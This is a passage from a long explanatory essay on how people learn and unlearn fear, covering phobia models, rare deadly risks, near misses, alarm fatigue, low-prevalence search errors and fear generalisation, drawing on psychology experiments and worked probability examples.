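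Panic could also make the outcome depend on how much danger she expects at first. Suppose she panics only when she expects a danger above 5. If she begins at 9, meeting the calm dog makes her fear worse, but if she begins at 4, perhaps because the dog is a puppy in a cage, she perceives a danger of 3.7 and her fear fades over later meetings. This would be a reason to start with mild versions of the feared thing, as Alexander recommends.

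This repair assumes that she blames the dog for how the panic felt. In one sense she is right to, since being near dogs does make her miserable. Alexander describes patients who know that the dog won't hurt them but dread the panic attack. They increasingly expect misery, while their estimate of the chance of a bite may be falling.

A second repair is for her to record the probability that each dog is dangerous, rather than a verdict. Suppose she has met ten dogs and recorded nine as dangerous, so she gives the next dog a 90% chance of being dangerous. It behaves calmly, which safe dogs do three times as often as dangerous ones, and she correctly lowers her estimate to 75%. That is still high enough for her to keep away, so she records the dog as dangerous and forgets the number. Her record is now ten dangerous dogs out of eleven, or 91%. After ten such dogs it would be 95%. If she had instead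 added 0.75 of a dangerous dog to her tally, and kept adding the probability for each new dog, the same ten dogs would have brought the figure down to about 77%.

Her fear is even harder to unlearn if she follows the smoke detector principle. With a cut-off of a 1% chance of danger, she would file a dog as safe only if its behaviour were about 900 times as common among safe dogs as among dangerous ones. The principle would then work very badly for deciding what to remember, even though it works well for deciding whether to run. But it isn't clear why someone would remember the label and not the probability, as the reader who suggested this acknowledged. A simpler version is that people store their fears only roughly. Someone who could remember only whole numbers would round 8.6 back up to 9, so their fear would never decrease.

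She might also count her prior twice. Her general belief that dogs are dangerous starts at odds of 9 to 1, and the calm dog should lower it to 3 to 1. But if she treats "3 to 1 that this was dangerous" as new evidence and multiplies it by the original 9 to 1, she gets 27 to 1, and her belief rises from 90% to 96%. The 3 to 1 already included her prior, so she should have multiplied the 9 to 1 only by one-third, the factor that came from the dog's behavior.

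Double-counting makes fear worse only in people who start above 3 to 1. If she had begun at 2 to 1, the calm dog would have brought the odds to 2 to 3, and multiplying that by her original 2 to 1 would give 4 to 3. This is higher than the correct 2 to 3, but still lower than where she started. The harm also depends on how she combines evidence. In the example with 8.2, she also learned from a perception that already contained her expectation, but she averaged the two instead of multiplying them, so the error only slowed her learning.

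One reader who replied to Alexander recommended keeping the verdict on a particular dog separate from the estimate of how many dogs are dangerous. The estimate can influence the verdict, as long as one never counts the verdict as new evidence when updating the estimate. Someone who reasons this way can also revise old verdicts. After meeting enough friendly dogs, for example, she may decide that the one that rushed at her years ago only wanted to play.

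Finally, she may never consider the possibility that dogs are safe. Nobody can keep every explanation in mind, and she may be choosing between "dogs attack after a warning" and "dogs attack without warning". A calm dog fits the second better, so she becomes more convinced that dogs attack without warning. Bayes' rule only shifts belief among the explanations she is considering, so it can't introduce the idea that dogs are safe. This can last only if her explanations fit her experience well enough that she never looks for another. Theories in which learners infer *latent causes*, unobserved situations that explain which events occur together, offer one way to model when someone would look for a new explanation. Another reader doubted that this was a complete account, having found that a long, quiet camping trip loosened fixed views without supplying new evidence. That reader suspected that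 some possibilities are too frightening to consider.

### Telling a trap from slow learning

These explanations predict different things about someone who keeps meeting calm dogs and doesn't run away.

| What is going wrong | What happens to her expectation of danger | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learning only | It falls a little at every meeting | More meetings |
| She counts panic as harm | It rises, or stops falling while still too high | The same meetings with less panic |
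| She stores the label, not the probability | It rises while each dog still counts as dangerous | A dog so friendly that she has to count it as safe |
| She counts her prior twice | It rises if she started out very afraid and falls if she didn't | Judging what the dog did separately from what she thinks of dogs |
| She never considers that dogs are safe | It barely moves, then may drop suddenly | Taking the possibility of safety seriously, even without meeting more dogs |

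To test these explanations, an experimenter would need to ask the participant two separate questions before and after each meeting: how likely a bite is, and how unpleasant the meeting will be or was. If only the expected unpleasantness rose, panic would be the likely explanation. The experimenter could also film the meetings and ask strangers to describe the dog's behaviour. If the strangers saw a calm dog and the participant reported a lunge, she probably misperceived or misremembered it. Tracking where she looked would also help, because someone who stares at the floor for an hour has avoided the evidence even though she stayed in the room.

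The clearest sign of a trap would be fear that kept rising, or settled well above what the real danger justified, over many calm meetings in which the person watched the dog. The evidence would be stronger still if less frightened people became less afraid of the same dog. A single rise in fear after a calm meeting would not be enough, since ratings go up and down for many reasons.

Later work has made parts of this more precise, but it mostly describes expectations that outweigh the evidence, which slow learning would explain just as well. *Reframing PTSD for computational psychiatry with the active inference framework* adds a reason why people might give less weight to their senses under threat. In its account of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), preparing to fight, flee or freeze itself reduces the influence of sensory information on belief. The more frightened the woman is, the less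 the dog's behaviour would then affect what she believes. This could slow her learning almost to nothing, but it would not make a calm dog count as evidence of danger. *Predictive processing and candidate change processes in EMDR therapy* discusses a treatment in which patients recall distressing memories while moving their eyes from side to side. It also describes overly precise predictions that persist even when contradictory experience is available.

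Van den Bergh and colleagues called for computer simulations of their account and for experiments that vary expectation and input separately. Some of them had begun by modelling bodily symptoms, which can be strongly, weakly or not at all related to what is happening in the body. They had not yet modelled fear learning.

Gagne, Agai and colleagues (2022), in *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, came closer to separating the parts in an experiment. Students wrote profiles for an imaginary technology internship, then estimated how popular they would be as work partners, once before any feedback and again after each of 20 results showing whether someone had picked them over another person. The first estimate measures the prior, and the later ones show how people respond to good and bad news. Depression and anxiety differed in how they related to the two biases, so a gloomy expectation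 and a gloomy way of learning are not the same thing. But each student was either picked or not, which leaves little room for misperception, and being rejected by a stranger is very different from facing a growling dog.

The same arithmetic applies to beliefs other than fears. Suppose a man is sure, at odds of 9 to 1, that his dog is gentle. It growls at a visiting child, which he thinks a dangerous dog is three times as likely to do as a gentle one. His odds should drop to 3 to 1. If he instead decides that the growl was probably playful and counts it as equally strong evidence that the dog is gentle, his odds rise to 27 to 1 and he leaves the child in the room.

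## The case that too little fear is the neglected error

The man who leaves a child with his growling dog will probably see no harm done, and each uneventful visit will make him surer that he read the dog correctly. In the fox model, by contrast, overconfident animals soon learn to be more careful, because badgers are common and the foxes survive meeting them. When a harm is rare and severe, most people who run the risk see nothing go wrong, and those who do may not survive to learn from it.

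### Two hundred safe climbs

Suppose each climb of an icy slope carries a 0.1% chance of death. The chance of surviving 200 climbs is 0.999 to the power 200, or about 82%. If 1,000 people each set out to climb it 200 times, about 819 will survive and 181 will die. A newcomer who asks around will hear only from the survivors, who will say the slope is fine because all their own climbs were safe.

Two hundred safe climbs should reassure a careful learner only a little. That record is certain if the slope is harmless and 82% likely if it isn't, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely should end up only 55% sure that the slope is harmless. The fox learned far more from a single badger. But the Rescorla-Wagner learner described earlier, starting from an expectation of 0.30, would underestimate the risk after only 16 safe climbs.

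Suppose also that a rope would prevent any death, that using it takes 1 unit of effort per climb, and that dying is as bad as losing 10,000 units. Over 200 climbs, using the rope takes 200 units, while going without it leads to an average loss of about 1,800. But 82% of those who go without it survive and end up 200 units ahead of those who use it. Watching others, which helped timid animals lose needless fear, would spread overconfidence on this slope.

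If the harm is just as rare but survivable, about 18% of people are hurt at least once in 200 exposures. Those people may become too fearful for a while, and the rest stay too bold. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, cite research on young drivers who had a severe collision. The drivers were less likely to brake hard or turn sharply for at least two months afterwards, but some of the risky driving returned in the third month.

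### Learning from small samples

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between gambles for small sums. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each for free, as often as they liked, to see what it paid before making one choice for real money. In one problem, the choice was between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled. Across six problems, the groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and in every problem the samplers chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight.

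The samplers typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times per problem. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% outcome, about 392 of them will see it less than the expected two times, 285 exactly twice and 323 more often. The average across people is still two, because a few who see the outcome four or five times balance many who see it once or never. But each person acts on her own sample. In the experiment, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied.

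Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that this accounts for almost the whole result. They repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen (median correlation 0.97). When Fox and Hadar replaced the true odds with each student's estimates, most choices were also consistent with giving rare outcomes *extra* weight. On this account, people learn accurately from what they see, but the samples they see happen to be misleading.

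Later evidence suggests that small samples are the largest cause but not the only one. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Choices from experience and from stated odds differed by about 10 percentage points overall, and by about 20 when one option was safe. In about a third of trials, people stopped sampling before they had seen every possible outcome. But a gap remained even when the frequencies they saw were within a tenth of the true odds. Experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error still found an average gap of 14.8 points, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1.

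We can't subtract one of these figures from another to get the share due to small samples, because the experiments used different problems and some changed how people searched. A gap between the groups also doesn't prove that people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight. People who read the odds tend to give rare outcomes too much weight, and that alone would produce a gap.

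The clearest sign of a further bias comes from people with plenty of experience. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023), participants chose repeatedly between pairs of doors. In one pair, the safe door always lost 4 points, and the risky door lost 40 points a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The experimenters showed the results of both doors after every choice, so participants saw the large losses even when they avoided the risky door. In the second half of the experiment, they still chose the risky door 79% of the time.

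Mason and colleagues could roughly reproduce this with a model in which people recall three past outcomes at random and pick whichever door did better. The chance that three memories of the risky door contain no large loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, however many losses the person has seen. People took the risk 91% of the time when the rare bad outcome was not the most extreme one in the task, and slightly less often when it was.

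The two doors were equally good on average, so participants lost nothing by preferring one. A one-in-ten chance of losing a few points is also very different from a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Olschewski (2023) notes in *The future of decisions from experience* that most of this research uses a simplified choice between two options with numbers as feedback. For deadly risks, the case depends more on the icy slope calculation than on these experiments.

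That arithmetic applies to many ordinary risks. Seizures affect 2 in 10,000 children given the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and Hertwig and Wulff calculate that a doctor would have to give 3,466 vaccinations to have an even chance of seeing one. Here, weak fear of the rare harm probably leads the doctor to the right decision, while parents who read about the seizures may give them too much weight.

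Nearly 800,000 people live in the zone most at risk from Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. Hertwig and Wulff apply a rule from the mathematician Laplace: after *n* safe days, the chance that the next day will also be safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 safe years, that chance is more than 99.9%, but the chance that the next ten years will all be safe is only about two-thirds. The rule ignores everything geologists know about the volcano, but it shows how a safe record can justify confidence about tomorrow and still be poor evidence that the next decade will be safe.

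### Near misses

Near misses could fill some of the gap, because they happen more often than disasters. Suppose climbers die on 0.1% of climbs and slip but catch themselves on 1%. Over 200 climbs, 87% of people would have at least one such slip. What they learn from it depends on how they count it. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a slip that ends well counts as zero harm, just like an uneventful climb, so it lowers the expectation of danger.

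People often seem to count near misses as successes. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the outcome varied. Participants who read that the mission had escaped disaster by luck rated the manager about as highly as those who read of a plain success, and higher than those who read of a failure.

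The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 found a similar pattern. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had images. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. A piece of it then broke Columbia's wing, and seven astronauts died. Such investigations start from a disaster, so they don't show how many ignored near misses led to nothing. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments are better evidence of the bias, though they involved imaginary projects.

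### Prey that no longer know their predators

Animal populations can lose a fear quickly. In 2003 conservationists moved northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, to an island without dingoes or cats to save them from poisonous toads. Chris Jolly and colleagues tested the island quolls' descendants 13 generations later and reported in 2018 that they did not avoid the smell of either predator. Mainland quolls avoided both smells, and so did their captive-born young, which had never met a dingo or a cat. The fear therefore seems to have been largely inherited, and the island population seems to have lost it by evolution rather than by forgetting.

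Joel Berger and colleagues studied moose in places where wolves and bears were returning after 50 to 130 years. They reported in 2001 that bears in Scandinavia killed adult moose at unusually high rates. Around Yellowstone, though, mothers that lost calves to wolves became highly sensitive to wolf howls, and moose adjusted within a single generation. The mothers could learn because the wolves had killed their calves but not them. Experience can correct too little fear even of a deadly danger, provided that someone who will face the danger again survives to remember it.

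In people, the memory of a danger may last no longer than the lives of those who witnessed it. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of major floods in the history of 1,300 settlements. After a flood, people moved to safer ground, but by the second generation they were moving back towards the river.

### Rare targets

Professional searchers also miss dangers they seldom meet. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

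In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's routine work, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in this session. The X-rays were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the difference, but the radiologists' knowledge that the later session was not real screening might.

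Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe two likely reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They stop searching sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they report a target. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changes. As in airport screening, the rarity of the target is a reason to require more evidence, but the harm of a miss is a reason to require less.

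Feedback seems to affect how far the threshold moves. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which people who learned after each trial whether they had been right became more reluctant to report rare targets, perhaps because nearly every trial confirmed that nothing was there. Without feedback, the shift was often smaller or absent. In some tasks where people sorted items into categories, it reversed, and they began to count milder cases as examples when clear ones became rare. So rarity alone doesn't always make people less alert. Repeated confirmation that nothing is there is more likely to, and someone who ignores a growl and comes to no harm gets the same kind of feedback.

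### Alarms that nobody answers

False alarms can cause missed dangers by teaching people to stop responding. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to about the same share of alarms as they expected to be true.

Suppose a siren warns villagers about the noises in the earlier lion example, where lions made 50 of every 1,000 noises, and the villagers match their responses in this way.

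| When the siren sounds | Lions it warns of | Share of alarms that are true | Lions the villagers run from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.17 (lowest cost if everyone responds) | 48 | 11% | 5 |
| Above 1 | 42 | 22% | 9 |
| Above 2.47 (fewest errors) | 16 | 71% | 11 |

The most sensitive siren protects these villagers least. They would do best to run every time it sounded, because an 11% chance of a lion is well above the 1% cut-off for running. But whoever sets the siren has to allow for how they actually respond.

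Ignoring someone else's alarm can also be sensible. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, modelled animals that hear another species' alarm calls and either flee or stay. Listening is most beneficial when both species are similarly vulnerable to the predator. A caller that is much more vulnerable than the listener will flee from things the listener can safely ignore. Hornbills, for example, respond to monkeys' alarm calls for eagles, which hunt both, but not to their calls for leopards.

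Turner and colleagues were also surprised to find that the most useful callers in the model made more errors in total. These callers gave many false alarms in order to miss few predators, which is what a listener facing the same danger wants. A listener should care more about whether the caller has the same things to lose than about how often the caller is wrong. The makers of a hospital monitor, for instance, may face blame for a missed emergency, but they lose no time when a nurse answers a false alarm.

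Tornado warnings offer the best-known test in people. About three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. In a 2009 study of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes and places. They also concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or the reverse, because false alarms and missed tornadoes had about equally large effects.

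Survey results conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms, although residents' impressions of the false-alarm rate did not match the real one. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people took shelter. People who *believed* false alarms were common were more likely to shelter. I would give the casualty figures more weight in judging whether false alarms do harm, because surveys record what people remember or say they would do rather than what they did. But those figures can't show that weaker responses caused the extra deaths, since areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis missed.

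Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours to see how they responded to monitor alarms. On the ordinary ward, 99% of the monitors' clinical alarms needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when there had been more of these alarms in the previous two hours. They may have learned to distrust the monitors, but they may also have been busier at those times. Either way, needless alarms probably draw nurses' attention away from real ones.

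### Remedies

One remedy is to make the danger seem less rare. Many countries require airport scanners to project images of imaginary weapons into real luggage and to tell the screener afterwards that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried a similar method with students searching for a letter T among Ls. For 50 of the students, they scattered 50 test targets among 250 ordinary trials, which raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. These students found more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. But they improved mainly at finding targets that looked like the test ones, so fake guns might do little to help a screener notice an unfamiliar explosive.

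The method has produced more false alarms with harder images. In a simulated breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding targets raised detection but almost tripled false alarms, to about 20%, which would be too many for a real screening programme. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven remedies. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In most of these results, people seem to have lowered their threshold for reporting a target, which may be worthwhile if a miss is bad enough.

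Kunar and colleagues tried to motivate searchers instead, with 20 untrained people in each group. They falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice the usual rate. Those participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. When the experimenters also criticised their false alarms, the benefit disappeared and false alarms remained more frequent than usual. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people find letters but not cancers. Reading about why screening matters reduced missed cancers with no detectable rise in false alarms, which is encouraging but needs testing with radiologists.

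Drills give people experience of a danger without the harm. Nearly all of the roughly 3,000 schoolchildren in the Japanese town of Kamaishi, who had practised evacuating, survived the 2011 tsunami. Stories can have a similar effect. On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, where people had passed down an account of a 1907 tsunami, only seven of about 78,000 residents died in the 2004 tsunami. Neither case had a control group, and nearby high ground also helped. Some experimental support comes from bilbies, rabbit-sized marsupials that survived better in the wild if they had first lived in a large enclosure with a few feral cats.

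Reporting near misses gives an organisation many more warnings than disasters alone would, but people have to recognise them as warnings. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became bolder when they thought of a near miss as a disaster that *did not* happen, and more careful when they thought of it as one that *almost* happened. A report on the slipping climber should therefore say how far she would have fallen. Pilots in the United States have reported near misses confidentially since 1976. Flying has become much safer since then, but so many other things have changed that we can't tell how much the reports contributed.

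Public warnings may work better if they state the probability. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Modestly reducing the false alarms did little to improve their decisions, but telling them the chance of freezing made them follow the advice more often and decide better. Someone who hears "30%" needn't conclude that the forecaster was wrong when the roads stay clear. Hospitals can more easily remove alarms that need no response. Staff at Boston Medical Center reported in 2014 that changing the settings on heart monitors cut audible alarms by 89% without harming patients.

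Hertwig and Wulff report that people give a warning more weight if they hear it before they start making a decision than if they hear it after a run of safe experiences. A climber should therefore hear about the 181 deaths before her first climb, because after a hundred safe climbs she will weigh them against her own experience.

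## Whether false alarms follow the costs of error

After hearing about the 181 deaths, a climber may start using a rope because she now thinks a fall is more likely, or because she has pictured how bad one would be. False alarms could arise in the same two ways. If they are a side effect of a good defence, as the smoke detector principle holds, people should act on weaker evidence when missing a real danger would hurt them more, and fear should spread furthest beyond the original cue when the harm is severe. If they are mistakes in learning, like those of foxes with early bad luck, they should depend on each person's experience.

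Experiments give both ideas some support. People shift their thresholds when an experimenter sets a penalty for each kind of error, but frightening them without changing the penalties usually leaves their thresholds where they were.

### Fear and the threshold

For *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* (2022), de Voogd, Hagenberg and colleagues asked 52 people whether a faint striped pattern had appeared on a screen just before another image covered it. The colour of a dot showed whether a shock was possible on that trial, and a shock followed on 15% of the threat trials. People's hearts slowed more and their palms sweated more on threat trials, which showed that the threat worked.

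Sensitivity was slightly higher under threat (1.66 standard deviations) than in safety (1.55). With a threshold midway between the curves, this difference would raise the share of correct answers from about 78% to 80%. The experimenters detected no change in the threshold.

How often people had recently seen the pattern changed how readily they reported it, although fear did not. Before the main trials, participants went through a block in which the pattern appeared either 20% or 80% of the time. Afterwards it appeared on half the trials for everyone, but people who had just seen it rarely set their threshold 0.53 standard deviations above the midpoint, compared with 0.20 for people who had just seen it often. With curves 1.6 standard deviations apart, those thresholds give false-alarm rates of about 9% and 16%.

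The higher sensitivity seems to conflict with the view of Van den Bergh's team that people prone to negative emotion take in less detail when they feel threatened, though the team were describing a lasting trait and these were ordinary volunteers facing a brief threat. *Modeling Trait Anxiety* (Raymond, Steele and Seriès, 2017) reviews other experiments in which the threat of a shock helped people detect threats but made them worse at tasks with emotional distractions.

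The unchanged threshold is weaker evidence against the smoke detector principle than it may seem. The shocks depended on the colour of the dot, and missing the stripes did not make a shock more likely, so a person who cared only about avoiding shocks had no reason to report more stripes. The experiment therefore counts against the cruder idea that fear lowers every threshold, rather than the idea that a threshold depends on the cost of a miss.

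*Threat of Shock and Aversive Inhibition* describes an experiment that varied both the threat of a shock and the payoffs, which favoured pressing a button in some conditions and holding back in others. When the payoffs favoured pressing, people pressed on 71% of the trials that called for it, compared with 57% otherwise. They also pressed wrongly on 47% of the remaining trials, compared with 36%. These averages suggest that the threshold for pressing moved by about a third of a standard deviation, as far as it had moved with the frequency of the stripes. The threat of a shock changed neither rate, and the statistical comparison favoured models without an effect of threat by at least 21 to 1. Together with the Zurich experiment, in which unequal penalties made people guess red far more often, this is good evidence that people adjust to costs they can see.

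*Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* reports two experiments in which threat alone made people quicker to respond. Participants faced an opponent on a screen who drew either a gun or a phone, and they had to shoot only if it was a gun. Under threat of shock, they shot faster and were more often right when the opponent drew a gun. In the larger experiment, with 54 people, they also shot more often when the opponent drew a phone. The smaller experiment, with 22 people, did not show this increase.

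A lower threshold would produce more hits and more false alarms, but so could haste. The stripes experiment made people wait four seconds before answering, whereas a frightened person in a shooting task may fire before looking properly. If the shock in such a task punishes people for shooting too late, it also makes a miss worse, so a lower threshold is sensible.

Haste doesn't always have this effect, though. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* tested military personnel on a similar task. Under threat of shock, they responded sooner and with less confidence, but they told friend from enemy about as well as before. Their readiness to shoot depended instead on the quality of the picture. When it was unclear, they shot more often and hit more enemies and more friends.

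Merely thinking about danger seems to have little effect on bias. *Signal Detection on the Battlefield* prompted some participants to think about protecting themselves before they sorted faces into friends and enemies by their insignia. Averaged over the eight kinds of face, the bias was −0.04 with the prompt and −0.05 without it, although the prompt's effect differed between kinds of face.

### How far fear spreads

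A woman bitten by an Alsatian may come to fear other Alsatians, then all large dogs, and perhaps a spaniel. Psychologists call this spread *generalisation*. *A new approach for modeling generalization gradients* traces its measurement to Guttman and Kalish, who trained pigeons to peck a key of one colour and then offered them keys of other colours. The more a key's colour differed from the trained one, the less the pigeons pecked. Psychologists call a plot of response against similarity a *generalisation gradient*. In fear experiments, researchers pair one circle or tone with a shock and then measure the response to a range of others that are never paired with one.

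Dunsmoor and Paz (2015) explain wide gradients by arguing that a miss does more harm than a false alarm, so it is worth responding to things that only resemble the dangerous one. To see how this would work under the rule from Nesse's lion example, suppose a person thinks the trained circle has a 40% chance of bringing a shock, and that the chance halves with each step in size away from that circle.

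| How bad a shock is, compared with bracing for one | She braces when the chance exceeds | Circles she braces for |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times as bad | 12.5% | The trained circle and those 1 step away |
| 16 times as bad | 6.3% | Up to 2 steps away |
| 32 times as bad | 3.1% | Up to 3 steps away |

Each doubling of the harm adds one step to the spread of her fear, while her estimates of the chance stay the same.

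Experiments support the prediction that worse harm makes fear spread further. In *Threat Intensity Widens Fear Generalization Gradients*, Dunsmoor, Kroes and colleagues (2017) compared separate groups of volunteers and found that fear generalized more widely after stronger shocks. *Dominant activities of fear engram cells in the dorsal dentate gyrus* cites a related finding that mice given more foot shocks in one cage also became more afraid of a similar cage.

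But a stronger shock may also produce stronger learning, which alone could make a gradient look wider. Suppose a mild shock leaves a response of 1 to the trained circle and a strong one leaves a response of 2, and both halve with each step. If the equipment can't detect responses below 0.3, the mild group will seem afraid of circles up to one step away and the strong group of circles up to two steps away, even though the two gradients have the same shape. The result in mice is harder still to interpret, because six shocks give an animal more evidence of danger than three do, as well as more pain. The clearest way to separate the two explanations would be to ask people how likely they think a shock is. If the gradient widens only because a stronger shock is worse to miss, stronger shocks should widen the spread of defensive responses but not of these estimates.

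Learning history can change the shape of a fear gradient even when the harm stays the same. Dunsmoor and LaBar (2013), in *Effects of Discrimination Training on Fear Generalization Gradients*, paired the same blue-green colour with shocks in two groups. One group learned that a colour at the blue end of the range was safe, and the other learned that a colour at the green end was safe. In later tests with colours on both sides of the threat colour, the two groups' gradients were skewed in opposite directions. The shocks were equally bad for both groups, so the harm from missing a threat can't explain the difference.

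People also seem to bring their own assumptions about what is dangerous. In *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, some participants learned that the smallest of eleven circles was safe and that the middle one could bring a shock. They then expected a shock most strongly from the largest circle, which had never come with one. When the largest circle was the safe one, fear did not shift towards the smallest in the same way, so people apparently took size itself as a sign of danger.

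Something similar can happen in memory. McClay et al. (2020), in *Generalization of conditioned fear along a dimension*, found that people who had learned to fear a frightened-looking face later misremembered an even more frightened face as the one that came with shocks. Those who had learned to fear a slightly happy face remembered it accurately. Remembering a face as more frightened than it was might be useful if more intense signals usually mean more danger, but the memory is still inaccurate.

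Patients with anxiety disorders tend to have flatter gradients. According to *Generalization of Conditioned Fear and Obsessive-Compulsive Traits*, fear in healthy people drops steeply as a shape becomes less like the dangerous one, but in patients with panic disorder or generalised anxiety disorder (persistent worry about many things) it falls gradually, in nearly a straight line. *A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (Cooper, van Dis and colleagues, 2022) pooled comparisons of this kind and found that fear spread further in patients. A milder version of this pattern appears in people without a disorder. Beckers and colleagues cite meta-analyses that link anxious traits to wider generalisation, though the results depend partly on which questionnaire and measure of fear the researchers used. They also suggest that patients may respond so strongly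 to the safe cue in ordinary conditioning experiments because it looks a bit like the dangerous one and their fear generalises to it.

These results show that patients differ but not why. A patient may find the shock worse than other people do, which would lower her best threshold. She may also think the lookalikes are more likely to bring a shock, or see less difference between them and the original cue. *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* reports that practice in telling cues apart reduced people's avoidance of harmless ones, which is encouraging for treatment. But this doesn't settle whether false alarms follow the costs of error, because someone who weighed those costs perfectly would also raise fewer false alarms once she could tell the cues apart, as the animal in the lion example did.

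### Fears that come easily

Early learning theorists assumed that an animal could link any cue with any harm equally well. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling published an experiment that contradicted this. Their rats drank flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise with each lick. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. Rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while rats that had received shocks did the reverse.

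A rat that simply became more fearful as the harm grew worse would have avoided both cues. The rats seem instead to have been born with a sensible assumption about causes, since in nature a bad taste often comes before sickness and almost never before a blow. Garcia's result is strong evidence for evolved biases in learning, but much weaker evidence about the role of costs.

The psychologist Martin Seligman applied the idea to phobias in the early 1970s and called it *preparedness*. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* summarises the claim as saying that people should learn certain fears faster, lose them more slowly and keep them regardless of what anyone tells them. Snakes and spiders became the standard examples.

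The best evidence for selective learning comes from monkeys. In experiments reported in 1989, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys videotapes of another monkey panicking, edited so that the same panic appeared to be a reaction to either a toy snake or flowers. Monkeys that saw the snake version became afraid of toy snakes, but those that saw the flower version did not come to fear flowers. In a further experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile in the same way, but not a toy rabbit. The monkeys' own experience can't easily explain the difference, because they had grown up without snakes or crocodiles and had watched the same display of fear. Natural selection could have produced the bias either because snakes killed many monkeys or because a snake bite did so much harm when it happened, and the experiment doesn't show which.

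The evidence that people are slow to lose such fears is much less consistent. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* reviews experiments since the 1970s that support the idea. In one, Soares and Öhman found that learned sweating responses were larger for pictures of snakes and spiders than for flowers and mushrooms, even in people with no particular fear of the animals. The review paper's own result, stated in its title, fits the idea that fear is stronger when a mistake would do more harm, although adults may also have learned which snakes are venomous.

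In 2018, however, Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed conditioning experiments with pictures of snakes and spiders and found that most results did not show the slower extinction Seligman had predicted. The third claim, that reasoning cannot shift these fears, is also in doubt. In some early experiments, participants' sweating responses to snakes and spiders continued after the experimenter told them there would be no more shocks. But in 2020 Camilla Luck and colleagues reported that such an instruction eliminated learned fear of snakes, spiders and guns.

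Where fear of snakes does outlast fear of flowers, something other than preparedness may explain it. Graham Davey argued in 1992 that people arrive at the laboratory already expecting unpleasant things to follow a snake. If so, they begin extinction with a stronger prior, which they may have picked up from stories. Peter Lovibond and colleagues suggested in 1993 that the threat of shocks temporarily heightens people's existing wariness of snakes. Ordinary experience evidently matters too, since the people studied in *Fear inoculation among snake experts* had low fear scores.

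Preparedness is therefore a weak test of whether fear follows the costs of error today. If natural selection set some of our thresholds for fear, it set them for the dangers our ancestors faced. A person whose fears suited those dangers could still worry far too much about spiders and too little about cars.

### Do calm people have more accidents?

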